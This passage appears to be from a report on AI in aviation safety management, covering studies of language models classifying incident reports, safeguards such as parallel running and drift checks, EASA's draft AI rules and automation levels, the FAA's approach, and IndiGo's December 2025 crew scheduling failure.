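Identifying causes is harder than assigning codes. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a very small model could extract hazards, human factors, consequences and other concepts from 300 NTSB narratives, and then link causes to effects. The model's best F1 score was 32% for concepts and 7% for links. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, and is low if either is low. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, scored 51% for concepts and 35% for links on a subset of 35 narratives. A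 model can identify two facts correctly and still reverse the link between them, as in the summary that gave the first officer's silence as the cause of the unstable approach.

The small model also had to support each concept with a quotation. In the set-up that identified concepts best, only 59% of the model's quotations appeared word for word in the narrative. Even a genuine quotation may not support its label. "Fourth early start in a row" appears in the first officer's report, but it would not justify the label "inadequate training". Software that displays a quotation next to every label can therefore look more reliable than it is.

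Nanyonga and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Xiang and colleagues, in which three models scored above 95% on a sample of NTSB reports. Xiang and colleagues checked whether the items the models produced were correct but did not penalise omissions, so a model that found only one of five causes could score 100%.

The largest of these projects provides the least information about accuracy. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Matthews, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to search 254,126 narratives from NASA's confidential reporting system (ASRS) for examples of pilots and controllers handling trouble well. The model extracted 146,517 examples of people responding to a problem but only 244 of people anticipating one. Reporters may rarely describe planning ahead, or the model may rarely recognise it, and Matthews reports no comparison with expert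 readers that could show which. The model's list of good responses to runway events also includes loss of control and failure to follow controllers' instructions, both of which an experienced pilot would have rejected immediately.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for the last step, drafting a risk assessment. The tool proposes how a given outcome, such as damage to an aircraft, might come about. It links each scenario to the most similar ASRS reports, so an analyst can check it against real events. It also gives a plausibility score, which measures how many combinations of the scenario's factors have occurred with that outcome at least once. A combination that occurred once in the data counts as much as one that occurs every week, so copying the score into the likelihood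 column of a risk assessment would be a serious mistake. The researchers state that the tool does not predict likelihood and that experts must review its output.

They also found that extra training on ASRS reports made the tool's output worse, while adding worked examples to the instructions improved it. Ahmadi and colleagues used a different method and found that training helped. A supplier's assurance that its model was "trained on aviation data" is therefore not evidence of quality.

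Models do much better on simple questions. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, a study of hospital reports, a model agreed with experts in 192 of 200 cases about whether a report concerned a medication error. But if a model made ten such yes-or-no decisions about each report, with 96% accuracy and independent errors, it would get all ten right for only 66% of reports. A department can expect better results from asking a model whether a report mentions fatigue than from asking it for a complete analysis.

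All the aviation tests with published accuracy scores used small or older models, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher. But airlines can't always use the strongest model, because they require confidential pilot reports to stay inside the company, as Matthews notes. This favours models that run on the airline's own computers. Whichever model the safety department chooses, its leaders need to know that model's error rates on the airline's own reports.

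### The Flight Safety Foundation's safeguards

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) is the most detailed public list of safeguards for this kind of work. The foundation, a non-profit, wrote it after a two-day forum in Brussels attended by about 240 people from airlines, regulators, manufacturers and other organisations. Each of its 40 entries pairs an opportunity or problem with practical precautions. It is a discussion paper, not a standard, and its entries are not formal recommendations or agreed positions of the participants. It reflects the concerns of experienced people but contains no test results to show which safeguards work best.

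Several of the safeguards are simple enough to check with one request:

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners | Every department assumes that another one is checking the tool | A name for each task, including data quality, model performance, human review and follow-up, and a recent decision by each person |
| Local validation | A tool that works for one airline misreads another's abbreviations or procedures | Error rates on the airline's own reports, with separate figures for pilots, cabin crew and engineers |
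| Audit logs | Nobody can find out why the airline missed a warning | The full history of one report from last year |
| Fallback | Reports pile up during an outage, or staff keep using a tool they no longer trust | Results from a day's work without the tool |

The forum report gives little detail on what an audit log should contain. Its entry on traceability repeats the cybersecurity precautions word for word, apparently by mistake. For the first officer's report, a useful log would hold the recording, the transcript, the model's version, instructions and output, and every change an analyst made. The Flight Safety Foundation advises keeping original reports beside AI summaries, which would let an analyst who goes back to the recording discover the missing "not".

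### Parallel running and confidence thresholds

Running the model in parallel with the analysts lets an airline find the model's weaknesses while the analysts are still reading the reports themselves. The analysts should classify each report before they see the model's answer, since otherwise they may simply agree with it. A third person can then settle the disagreements, some of which will turn out to be the analysts' mistakes. It also helps to have two analysts classify the same 100 reports independently. If they agree on only 80, a model that agrees with one of them on 78 is doing about as well as a second analyst.

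The trial has to last long enough to include enough of the rare but important reports. Suppose an airline receives 600 reports in three months, 30 of which mention fatigue, and the model finds 24 of those 30, or 80%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 61% to 92%. To measure it to within about 10 percentage points, the airline needs around 60 fatigue reports, or six months of parallel running. A leader should ask how many reports of each serious type the trial included, because the precision of each estimate depends on that number rather than on the total.

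A confidence threshold prevents staff from treating a guess as a finding. The forum participants wanted tools to say "I don't know" and pass doubtful cases to a person. One way to measure doubt is to ask the model the same question several times. In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, a study of police reports, researchers classified each report ten times and found that the model agreed with people more often when its own answers were consistent. An airline's results might look like this:

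| Agreement across ten runs | Reports | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten the same | 700 | 97% | 21 |
| Seven to nine the same | 200 | 85% | 30 |
| Six or fewer the same | 100 | 60% | 40 |

If analysts review the 300 less consistent cases and correct every error in them, the number of errors falls from 91 to 21, with less than a third of the reading. The remaining 21 are the hardest to find because the model's answers were wrong but consistent. If the transcript of the first officer's report describes the approach as stable when it was not, the model will probably give the same wrong answer ten times. Leaders should therefore ask for the error rate among the cases the model answered consistently, which requires analysts to check a random sample of them.

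### Monitoring drift

In a safety department, drift can start when staff change how they report, which is one of the causes the forum report lists. For example, if an airline replaces its long reporting form with a phone app, staff may write two sentences instead of two paragraphs. Each report then gives the model less information, even though nobody has changed the model.

An airline can detect drift with a small monthly check. Suppose 10% of the model's classifications were wrong when it entered service. Each month, an analyst classifies 50 random reports without seeing the model's answers, and should find about 5 errors. The department investigates if there are 10 or more. If the error rate hasn't changed, this threshold will cause a false alarm in about 2.5% of months, or roughly once every three years. If the error rate has doubled to 20%, the check has a 56% chance of detecting the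 change in a given month and a 91% chance within three months. A leader can decide whether three months is soon enough and pay for a larger sample if it isn't.

The department also needs a fixed set of labelled reports to run through the tool whenever the supplier updates it. The fixed set shows changes in the model, while the monthly sample also picks up changes in the operation. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that an organisation should define in advance what would make it retrain or retire a model. The evidence to ask for is the chart of monthly results, the limit that triggers action, and the name of the person who must act.

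*Aviation Safety Oversight Tools, Technologies, and Techniques* (Gilbert, Lamont and Bell, 2025), a technical report for the FAA, found that AI tools need data science expertise and continuing investment to maintain the data and improve the models. The report is about regulators, but an airline that budgets only for the licence will also lack the money for this work.

### Checking the supplier and planning an exit

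The company that sells a reporting tool often doesn't make the language model inside it. It may rent the model from a larger company, which can change or withdraw it. The forum report advises buyers to investigate suppliers, settle who has rights to the data, plan how to leave, and keep monitoring performance and security. For a safety department, the contract should answer at least these questions:

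- Which company runs the model, where do the reports go, and may anyone use them for training?
- How much notice will the airline get before the model changes, and can it test the new version or keep the old one for a while?
- How soon must the supplier report a security breach or a serious error that another customer has found?
- When the contract ends, can the airline take its original reports, labels and analysts' corrections with it in a format that other software can read?

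A leader can test the last answer before signing by asking the supplier to export 100 sample reports and having someone open them in another program. If this fails, the airline may later keep a poor tool because it would lose years of safety records by leaving.

Buyers can also test a model themselves with *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), a set of 300 multiple-choice questions on aviation rules, airport ground operations and operational scenarios, published with free testing software. A poor score would be a good reason to ask more questions. However, the test does not show whether a model can interpret a tired pilot's report, and Brooker and Hughes intended it for uses that are not safety-critical.

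### Just culture and AI monitoring

Safety reporting depends on just culture, the principle that an organisation does not punish people for honest mistakes they report. This protection does not extend to gross negligence or deliberate violations. The first officer admitted that she failed to challenge her captain. If she had expected the airline to use this against her, she could have said nothing, and the airline would never have learned about the roster.

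Even AI that works well can weaken this protection. A pilot chooses whether to file a report, but can't choose whether software analyses a radio recording. The Flight Safety Foundation sees value in analysing radio communications because it could reveal events that nobody reports, but warns that staff may regard the analysis as surveillance. If an airline receives 1,000 reports a year, voice analysis might find 80 further events, but the airline would lose 150 reports if distrust made staff file 15% fewer. Reports can also contain information that recordings lack. A recording may reveal a misheard instruction, but only the first officer can explain that she was too tired to speak up. The airline could also mistake the drop in reports for an improvement in safety.

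Text analysis creates a similar risk. An airline may remove the first officer's name from her report, but the late runway change, the date and the four early starts still identify the flight. A manager could always have used the roster to work out who she was. Software that can search both the reports and the roster would do it in seconds, perhaps when the manager only wants to know which crews have the most unstable approaches.

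The forum report advises organisations to define acceptable use, including for tools they already have, and to prevent the use of AI outputs for "inappropriate individual performance management or discipline". The airline still has to decide what counts as "inappropriate", which is difficult because managers can't reasonably ignore a recording that shows a captain deliberately breaking a safety rule. The airline therefore has to decide beforehand which conduct the protection doesn't cover and who will judge each case, which should not be the captain's own manager. A leader can ask to see the written agreement with staff representatives, the log of who has opened identifiable reports, and every request to identify a reporter, with the decision and the reasons for it.

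A staff survey can show whether people believe the agreement. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a 48-question survey that air traffic organisations across Europe have used, with just culture and reporting as one of its eight themes. Three experts went through the survey to judge how future AI assistants might affect safety culture, and found both risks and possible benefits. They did not measure what happened to staff, but an airline could do so by running the survey before a tool arrives and again a year later. It should watch for neutral answers as well as negative ones. According to the paper, a neutral answer can mean that someone would rather not say, and some people remain cautious even though the survey is anonymous.

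### What a small operator can do

A charter company with ten aircraft might receive 60 safety reports a year. That is too few to measure error rates for rare events, and the company probably has no data scientist. But one person can read all 60, which is better protection than most of the safeguards on the list. The company can use a language model to transcribe recordings, tidy summaries or suggest hazards that the safety manager hasn't considered, as long as the safety manager still reads every original.

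The forum participants thought smaller organisations should focus on a few principles, such as clear ownership, openness about where they use AI, and human checks, rather than try to build sophisticated tools themselves. A single page could name the person in charge, list what the tool may and may not do, forbid staff from pasting confidential reports into public chatbots, and explain how to work without the tool. US charter operators must have an SMS by May 2027, so some are probably choosing reporting software now. A small company has little power to negotiate contract terms, but it can ask the supplier for test results from operators of a similar size and refuse to buy without them.

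Small operators benefit most from comparing their reports with those of others, because a hazard that appears once in their own reports may appear 50 times across the industry. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, describes a shared incident database that removes identifying details and uses AI to classify reports and score their quality. The association also summarises reports and translates each airline's categories into a common set. A shared service like this lets one expert team validate and monitor the model for everyone. But an error in the model would affect everyone's figures in the same way, so each company should still check the labels on a few of its own reports.

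### When safeguards become paperwork

One objection to a list of 40 safeguards is that each produces a document, and the analysts who maintain these documents have less time to read reports. The safeguards could easily end up existing only on paper, as some companies' SMSs do. Too many requirements could also delay a useful tool while the backlog of unread reports grows, and leaving a fatigue report unread is at least as dangerous as classifying it badly.

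The objection is valid for safeguards that nobody uses to make a decision. A monthly drift check is worth the effort only if its results can lead to action, for example if 10 errors in a sample of 50 oblige a named person to investigate. Before approving any safeguard, a leader can ask what result would make the department restrict the tool, switch it off or read more reports. If nobody can name one, the airline should change the safeguard or drop it.

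The amount of checking should also depend on what the tool is used for. If a model only corrects spelling in reports that an analyst will read anyway, one owner and a rule about confidential data may be enough. If it is used to select which reports no analyst will read, it needs parallel running, a confidence threshold and regular checks of the reports it set aside. The forum participants favoured starting with small, clearly defined problems and measuring whether the tool improves safety, for example by helping staff identify hazards faster or by reducing repeat events. For the airline in the example, a good first measure would be the number of days between a fatigue report and a roster decision.

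## The European proposal for rules on trustworthy AI

The Flight Safety Foundation's safeguards are voluntary. In Europe, EASA is writing rules on many of the same subjects, and in November 2025 it published a first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The draft concentrates on what a developer must prove before an AI system enters service and leaves much of what operators must do to a follow-up proposal. In its public descriptions of the draft, EASA assigns duties to "organisations" rather than to the accountable manager, the European title for the accountable executive.

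### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates AI according to risk. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

These requirements reach aviation indirectly. Article 2 exempts high-risk systems from most of the Act if they are in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including aviation products. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, so that the European Commission must take the Section 2 requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response.

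Article 108 of the AI Act's 2024 text covers airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, but not air operations, which include airline dispatch. EASA wants a framework that could later extend to other parts of aviation, but the Act gave it more reason to start with a camera system that helps pilots land than with a tool that recommends routes to an airline's operations centre.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products with their own safety laws. It matters less in aviation than for toys or lifts, because an airline acquires new duties only when the Commission and EASA put them into aviation rules. The Commission's original draft of the Omnibus also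 proposed amending Regulation 2018/1139 to extend the Section 2 requirements to further areas, including air operations. Airlines should check whether the adopted text includes this amendment, since it affects how soon rules for dispatch tools are likely to follow.

The Act can also apply directly to an airline as an employer. Its list of high-risk uses includes some systems that monitor and evaluate staff, so software that scores pilots from their radio recordings could be high-risk even though it does not affect any aircraft.

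### A draft in two stages

NPA 2025-07 consists of an explanatory note and a set of draft specifications called DS.AI, with guidance on how to meet them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would run for three months from 10 November 2025. EASA later extended it by a month, to 10 March 2026.

The draft has no legal force. Detailed specifications are technical standards, and even after EASA adopts them, they bind a company only where a regulation or an approval refers to them. The follow-up proposal is supposed to add those references. The project's terms of reference list the rules EASA intends to amend, including those on aircrew, controller licensing, air traffic services, airports and ground handling. EASA planned to publish this proposal in 2026, and it had not appeared by the end of April, according to EASA's *Notices of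 Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) listed its recent work on AI and included only NPA 2025-07.

Manufacturers do not have to wait for the final rules. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA already handles applications case by case, using special conditions based on its earlier guidance. They expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Airlines buying a ground tool have no equivalent procedure, so for now they must rely on the risk assessment in their own SMS.

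### Who decides at each level

EASA classifies AI by how the system and its user divide decisions. The table combines the agency's definitions with the sublevels described in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* and 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*.

| Level | Who decides | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Nobody, because the output does not feed into a decision | No user works with the system directly |
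| 1A: support with information | A person | The person, before anything happens |
| 1B: support with decisions | A person, after seeing the system's suggestion | The person, before anything happens |
| 2A: cooperation | The system, for tasks a person has given it | The person who oversees it |
| 2B: collaboration | The system and the person, with tasks moving between them | The person who oversees it |
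| 3A: advanced automation | The system | A person can override it, but may have little time or opportunity |
| 3B: advanced automation | The system | Nobody can override it |

A level describes how an organisation uses a tool, so the same software can be at several levels. The program that classifies safety reports is at Level 0 if it sorts old reports for an archive and nobody acts on the labels. It is at Level 1A if analysts use the labels to find reports about fatigue. If the program files some reports away without anyone reading them, it has made a decision about each one. That fits EASA's description of Level 2, provided somebody oversees those decisions, even if the supplier sells the program as an assistant.

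A route adviser such as Flyways belongs at Level 1B, and 120magl uses route suggestions as its example of that level. The dispatcher chooses the route, and no change takes effect before that choice.

The hardest tool to classify is one that acts unless somebody stops it. Suppose a program changes the departure times of waiting flights, and each change takes effect after five minutes unless a duty manager cancels it. The airline would probably call this Level 2, because a person oversees the program. On a stormy afternoon, the program makes 40 changes an hour. The manager needs two minutes to check each one and can therefore check at most 30, so at least ten take effect unchecked every hour. For those changes, the program is working at Level 3A. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations", and an airline could use this arithmetic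 to answer that question before it buys the tool.

### What the draft leaves out

DS.AI applies only to Levels 1 and 2. Within them, 120magl lists four exclusions:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that keep learning while in use
- "hybrid" AI with a high safety impact
- AI tools that verify something without an independent human check

The draft excludes hybrid AI, which Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, defines as a mixture of techniques, giving large language models as an example. If the final text keeps that definition, even a language model with a large effect on safety would fall outside the specifications, although many safety departments are more likely to buy a language model than any other kind of AI. EASA has not yet described what evidence would be enough for tools outside the specifications, and their exclusion does not make them acceptable.

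For the remaining systems, the developer rates each hazard from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect) and estimates how likely it is. The rating determines an assurance level from AL2 to AL6, which sets how much evidence the developer needs. For example, 120magl suggests that an automated taxiing system might be rated H3 and need AL3, with rigorous testing and a fallback.

The lowest category of likelihood, "extremely improbable", means less than once in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, a developer would need three billion trouble-free hours to demonstrate this from experience alone, or about 340,000 years of continuous use of one system. For aviation's most critical equipment, developers instead combine tests with evidence that they designed and checked the equipment properly. EASA has had to work out what counts as proper design and checking for a model that nobody programmed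 line by line.

Airlines also use AI tools that are not part of any aircraft or air traffic system. In its September paper, EASA proposed that a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but that otherwise the level of qualification should match the risk. This weakens the argument that dispatchers are a sufficient check on Flyways, because a dispatcher who can check a route for storms and fuel but has no time to recalculate it has verified only part of it.

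### Proving that a model has learned the right thing

Engineers normally judge how thoroughly they have tested a program by its coverage, the share of its code that the tests have run. This doesn't work for a neural network, the most common kind of learned model for images and other complex data, because nearly every part of the network contributes to every answer. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

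EASA's alternative is learning assurance, which requires the developer to give good evidence that it has found and fixed any mistakes in how the model learned from its data. Conventional development follows a V shape, with design going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for collecting data, training the model and checking it, so engineers call the combination a W. The developer must document where the data came from, keep the training, validation and test data independent, and show that the model performs well on cases it has not seen. If the model runs on different hardware than it was trained on, the developer must also show that the move did not change its behaviour.

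Training and test data may not be independent even when they contain different flights. Suppose a supplier has data on 1,000 flights around 20 storms and picks 200 flights at random to test its route model. Almost every test flight will have passed a storm that also appears in the training data, so the score will overstate how well the model handles new storms. Holding back all the flights from four of the storms would be a fairer test. An executive can ask which method the supplier used without understanding neural networks.

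All this evidence depends on describing the conditions in which the system will work, which EASA calls the operational domain. A narrower "operational design domain" describes the conditions for the learned part of the system. The developer must show that the data leave no dangerous gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one method EASA suggests is to divide the range of conditions into small boxes and check how much data each contains. The paper says that providing this evidence is a "significant engineering hurdle" when there are many conditions.

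The number of boxes grows quickly as factors are added. If a route adviser depends on six factors, such as wind, storm strength and traffic, and the developer divides each into ten bands, there are a million boxes, one for each combination of bands. An airline with 1,500 flights a day would need almost two years to put one flight in each, even if no two flights fell in the same box. A seventh factor would make it 18 years. Many boxes describe weather that never happens, and the developer can explain why it left them out. But dangerous conditions are often rare, so the boxes that matter most may well contain almost no flights.

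*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) makes the related criticism that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives "only limited guidance" on turning assumptions about the whole operation into evidence about the model. Two developers could both follow the framework and produce files that are hard to compare. Until standards bodies agree on methods, an airline should ask for the list of conditions behind the evidence and have its own dispatchers or engineers check that list for omissions.

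### Explanations, people and ethics

EASA distinguishes between two kinds of explanation. Developers and auditors need to understand why a model behaves as it does so that they can find faults. Users need an explanation that is relevant, detailed enough and early enough to help them decide. For example, a note that a route saves seven minutes but depends on an uncertain storm forecast after 5 p.m. would help a busy dispatcher see what to check, whereas a technical chart of the model's inputs would be useless to them.

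When a model cannot be fully explained, EASA expects additional safety measures. This approach is more flexible than that of the pilots' associations, which reject "black box" systems, but it works less well when the person who has to catch the errors gets no help in recognising them.

On human factors, EASA accepts that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for a workable role that includes training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover afterwards. Given how many automation failures pilots missed in the simulator experiments, this is a sensible starting point. But a developer can prove only that a trained user can supervise the system under test conditions, and cannot know whether an airline will later double the number of flights assigned to each desk.

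In Waller's slides, the ethics assessment covers privacy, unfair bias, environmental and social effects, gaps in competence and the loss of skills. Several of these are also safety hazards, since a fallback depends on people's skills and a biased model may give worse advice to one fleet than to another. Waller links the objectives to the AI Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. According to the slides, organisations must also keep assessing the ethical aspects and adapting their training.

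EASA also surveyed aviation professionals in 2024 and 2025 and presented the results in *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*. The survey used specific examples, such as an AI system that assigns airlines to airport terminals. EASA asked respondents how acceptable they found this system, and asked those who did not accept it what would change their minds and what other ethical concerns they had. An airline could ask its staff the same questions about a planned tool. Managers could then use the acceptance scores to estimate how much resistance to expect, and the objectors' answers to decide what to fix before launch.

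### Where the accountable executive comes in

The system must keep working after approval, and Halldale quotes EASA as requiring organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The model must not learn while in service, so developers must retrain it separately and introduce each new version through a controlled change. EASA also wants systems to record data for monitoring, safety assessment and accident investigation.

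Meeting most of these requirements takes work from both the developer and the operator. The developer's column in the table is based on EASA's published accounts. The operator's column adds duties that European operators already have under their SMS, because the follow-up proposal has not yet settled the details. The final column follows from the accountable executive's existing control of money, staff and operations.

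| Requirement | Developer must prove | Operator must do | What needs the accountable executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The system works within stated limits | Keep its use within them and notice when new routes or seasons fall outside | Power to suspend a tool that operations have outgrown |
| Risk assessment | It has found the system's hazards, including those specific to AI, and reduced them | Assess the hazards of using the system in its own operation | Rules on which manager may accept the remaining risk |
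| Data and training | The data represent the conditions of use, and the model copes with new cases | Validate the tool on its own data | Money for validation before the purchase |
| Explanation | Users receive reasons in time to act on them | Train staff and check that the reasons help them find errors | A workload that leaves time to read them |
| Human factors | A trained person can supervise, override and recover | Keep staffing and skills at the level the developer assumed | Staffing levels |
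| Ethics | It has identified and reduced risks such as bias and loss of skill | Keep assessing these risks and adapt training | An agreement with staff on the use of their data |
| Monitoring | The system records enough to reveal a decline | Watch the indicators and investigate deviations | Regular review of results and the power to stop the tool |

The accountable manager already answers for the operator's whole management system, including any AI tool, so EASA could argue that the rules don't need to mention this person separately. That is probably right legally, and repeating the duty for each technology would clutter the rules.

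A manager who lets the report classifier file reports unread, or shortens the time for cancelling a departure change, has moved the tool to a higher level. The developer may never hear of the change, and it may look too small to need a new risk assessment. The follow-up proposal could require the accountable manager to name the official who approves each tool's level of use and any later increase, and airlines can adopt the same rule now.

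### When nobody is present

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, the guidance from which it develops its rules. The previous issue, from March 2024, covered Levels 1 and 2. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue adds Level 3, including operations in which the user is remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. Comments were due by 12 August. The proposed issue is guidance for discussion and is further from becoming law than NPA 2025-07.

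Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA foresees no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. AI is improving much faster than those dates suggest, but a developer with a very capable system would still have to produce the evidence for approval, and there is no agreed way to do that yet for critical functions.

At Level 3, nobody is on duty to reject a bad route or question a strange label, so the person whom airlines usually cite as the safeguard is gone. For a fleet of driverless baggage tractors, managers would make all the human decisions in advance: how fast the tractors may go, which roads they may use, in what weather they must stop, and who responds to an alarm at night. After an accident, investigators would therefore have fewer front-line actions and more management decisions to examine.

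In its September paper, EASA suggested that regulators ask who "remains responsible for the decision or action" under advanced automation. The accountable executive remains accountable, but it is harder to say who is responsible, because no person carries out the task. The operator would have to assign the remaining tasks, such as setting the limits, monitoring the performance data and stopping the system, and give each person enough authority to do them.

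### Objections to the draft

The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority", and warned against rules that could appear to give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Level 2 gives AI such authority, because the system takes some decisions itself. But autopilots have acted under supervision for decades, and pilots do not object to them. The association argues more convincingly that AI should meet the same certification standards as other equipment. EASA largely agrees. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the agency does not allow less rigour for a learned component just because it is a small part of a larger system.

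The pilots also worry that a system at the edge of its operating conditions may stop giving answers or invent one without alerting the user. Written operating limits offer little protection unless the system can detect that it has crossed them. A buyer can test this by running the tool in conditions it was not designed for and checking whether it raises an alarm.

Data rights may be harder to resolve. The association wants companies to use pilots' data only with collective consent, and it wants a legal agreement that compensates pilots for any commercial benefit. EASA's framework increases the demand for this data, because developers need it to train models and operators need it to monitor them. If the pilots of one fleet refused consent, the model would have less training data from that fleet and might perform worse for it. An airline that negotiates the agreement with pilots before it signs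 with a supplier can write the same limits into both contracts.

Industry played a large part in preparing the draft. The rulemaking group included Amazon, Boeing, Thales, the training company CAE and the FAA, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. These organisations know what evidence is technically possible, but several of them will have to meet the rules or sell products under them. The exclusions suggest that they did not get everything a supplier might want. A small operator has more reason to worry about cost. 120magl lists the initial expense of compliance and the immaturity of assurance methods among the main challenges, and suppliers are likely to pass on part of that expense.

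### The American approach

EASA wrote general guidance before approving products, while the FAA starts with individual products and expects standards to follow. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out seven principles, including working within existing safety rules, starting with lower-risk uses, and approving models that no longer learn before considering models that still learn.

Collins Aerospace provided an early test with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company deliberately chose a low-risk function. It described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the FAA's procedure for settling new certification questions. A Collins employee co-wrote the comparison,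 so this is partly the applicant's own account.

The European and American regulators use different methods, but both begin with low-risk functions and frozen models, and both want evidence about data, operating conditions and performance. The main disadvantage of the American approach is that a company can learn what the FAA will accept only by applying or by studying earlier cases. In Europe, a company can read the objectives in advance but may find that there is no agreed way to meet them. A manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same model.

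For airlines, the comparison shows a gap in both systems. The Collins network advises a pilot on altitude, and the company had to agree with the FAA on its evidence because the network is part of the aircraft's equipment. Flyways advises a dispatcher on the whole route, and Alaska and the supplier say it needed no separate approval. Both would be at Level 1B on EASA's scale. The European draft classifies tools by what they do rather than where they are installed. This is one of its best features, but it will help with dispatch only if the follow-up proposal extends the rules to air operations.

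In one of its principles, the FAA warns against treating AI as a person and, according to the summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues, holds the people who design and develop it accountable. That makes sense when the FAA is certifying equipment, but the airline's accountable executive still answers under Part 5 for how the airline uses that equipment.

### Is AI a team member?

EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", a term it introduced in its 2024 guidance. The Flight Safety Foundation's forum report rejects describing AI as a team member, and the FAA similarly warns against treating it as a person. ECA and IFALPA want AI to support pilots, with humans keeping full control and accountability.

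EASA's term makes sense for design because, at Level 2, the software takes over tasks and the person needs to know what it is doing, what it will do next and how to take a task back. 120magl's summary of DS.AI includes shared situational awareness, changes in who does what, and error handling. Engineers who thought of the system as a simple tool might neglect all three. Calling it a tool could also hide that it makes decisions.

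Software cannot explain a decision to an investigator, refuse an unsafe instruction or lose a licence in a way that makes it answerable, as a human team member can. Calling it a team member may also encourage people to trust it as they would an experienced colleague. EASA seems aware of this danger. Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* cites an objective for Level 2 that requires a system to carry no risk of creating attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour or manipulating its user.

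EASA has a better argument than its critics about design but a weaker one about accountability. An airline can therefore keep the design requirements and leave the word "team" out of its manuals. If a manual states that "the dispatcher and the routing assistant jointly monitor the flight", a dispatcher could reasonably say after an aircraft flies into a storm that they were relying on the assistant. A better version would state that the program sounds an alert when it detects a storm on the route, and that the dispatcher checks the weather every 30 minutes whether or not there has been an alert. The dispatcher then has a definite task, and the airline's managers have to provide enough staff to do it.

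## IndiGo, December 2025: crew scheduling and penalties for named managers

In early December 2025, IndiGo, India's largest airline, did not have enough pilots who could legally fly its schedule. In three days it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers. India's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), blamed poor planning, rosters with too little margin and weak software support. It fined the company and cautioned or warned six managers. The inquiry did not attribute the failure to AI, but airlines have long left much of their crew planning to software, and in this case the regulator held both the airline and individual managers to account when the plan failed.

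### How software builds a roster

Crew planning usually starts with pairings, which are sequences of flights that begin and end at a crew's home base and that one crew can legally fly. The software generates a very large number of possible pairings, gives each a cost for pay, hotels and travel, and looks for the cheapest set that covers every flight. In its simplest form, the problem is to

minimise Σ cⱼxⱼ, subject to Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ = 1 for every flight i

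Here cⱼ is the cost of pairing j, xⱼ is 1 if the airline uses that pairing and 0 if it doesn't, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if the pairing includes flight i. The duty and rest rules determine which pairings are on the list. A second program then assigns the chosen pairings to individual pilots, allowing for leave, training and weekly limits. When flights run late on the day, controllers revise the plan using standby pilots.

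Unlike a learned model, this kind of software follows an objective and rules that people wrote, but the formula doesn't reward spare capacity. A standby pilot adds cost and covers no flight, so the cheapest roster has no standbys unless someone requires them. The formula also doesn't reward letting a pilot finish two hours before the legal limit. An airline can require a minimum number of standbys or a one-hour margin inside every limit, but both make the roster look less efficient, so management has to decide how much efficiency to give up.

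### Ten captains and a longer rest

Suppose a base has ten captains and 60 duties to cover each week. Every duty lasts 11 hours, each captain starts at the same time every day, and the roster repeats every seven days. If a captain works six days in a row, the last duty ends 131 hours after the first began, and the next week's first duty starts at hour 168. The captain gets 37 hours of rest, one more than a 36-hour rule requires.

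The ten captains cover all 60 duties, but the roster is fragile. If a captain's sixth duty ends 90 minutes late, their rest falls to 35.5 hours. The airline must then delay the first flight of the next week or find another captain, and every other captain is fully booked.

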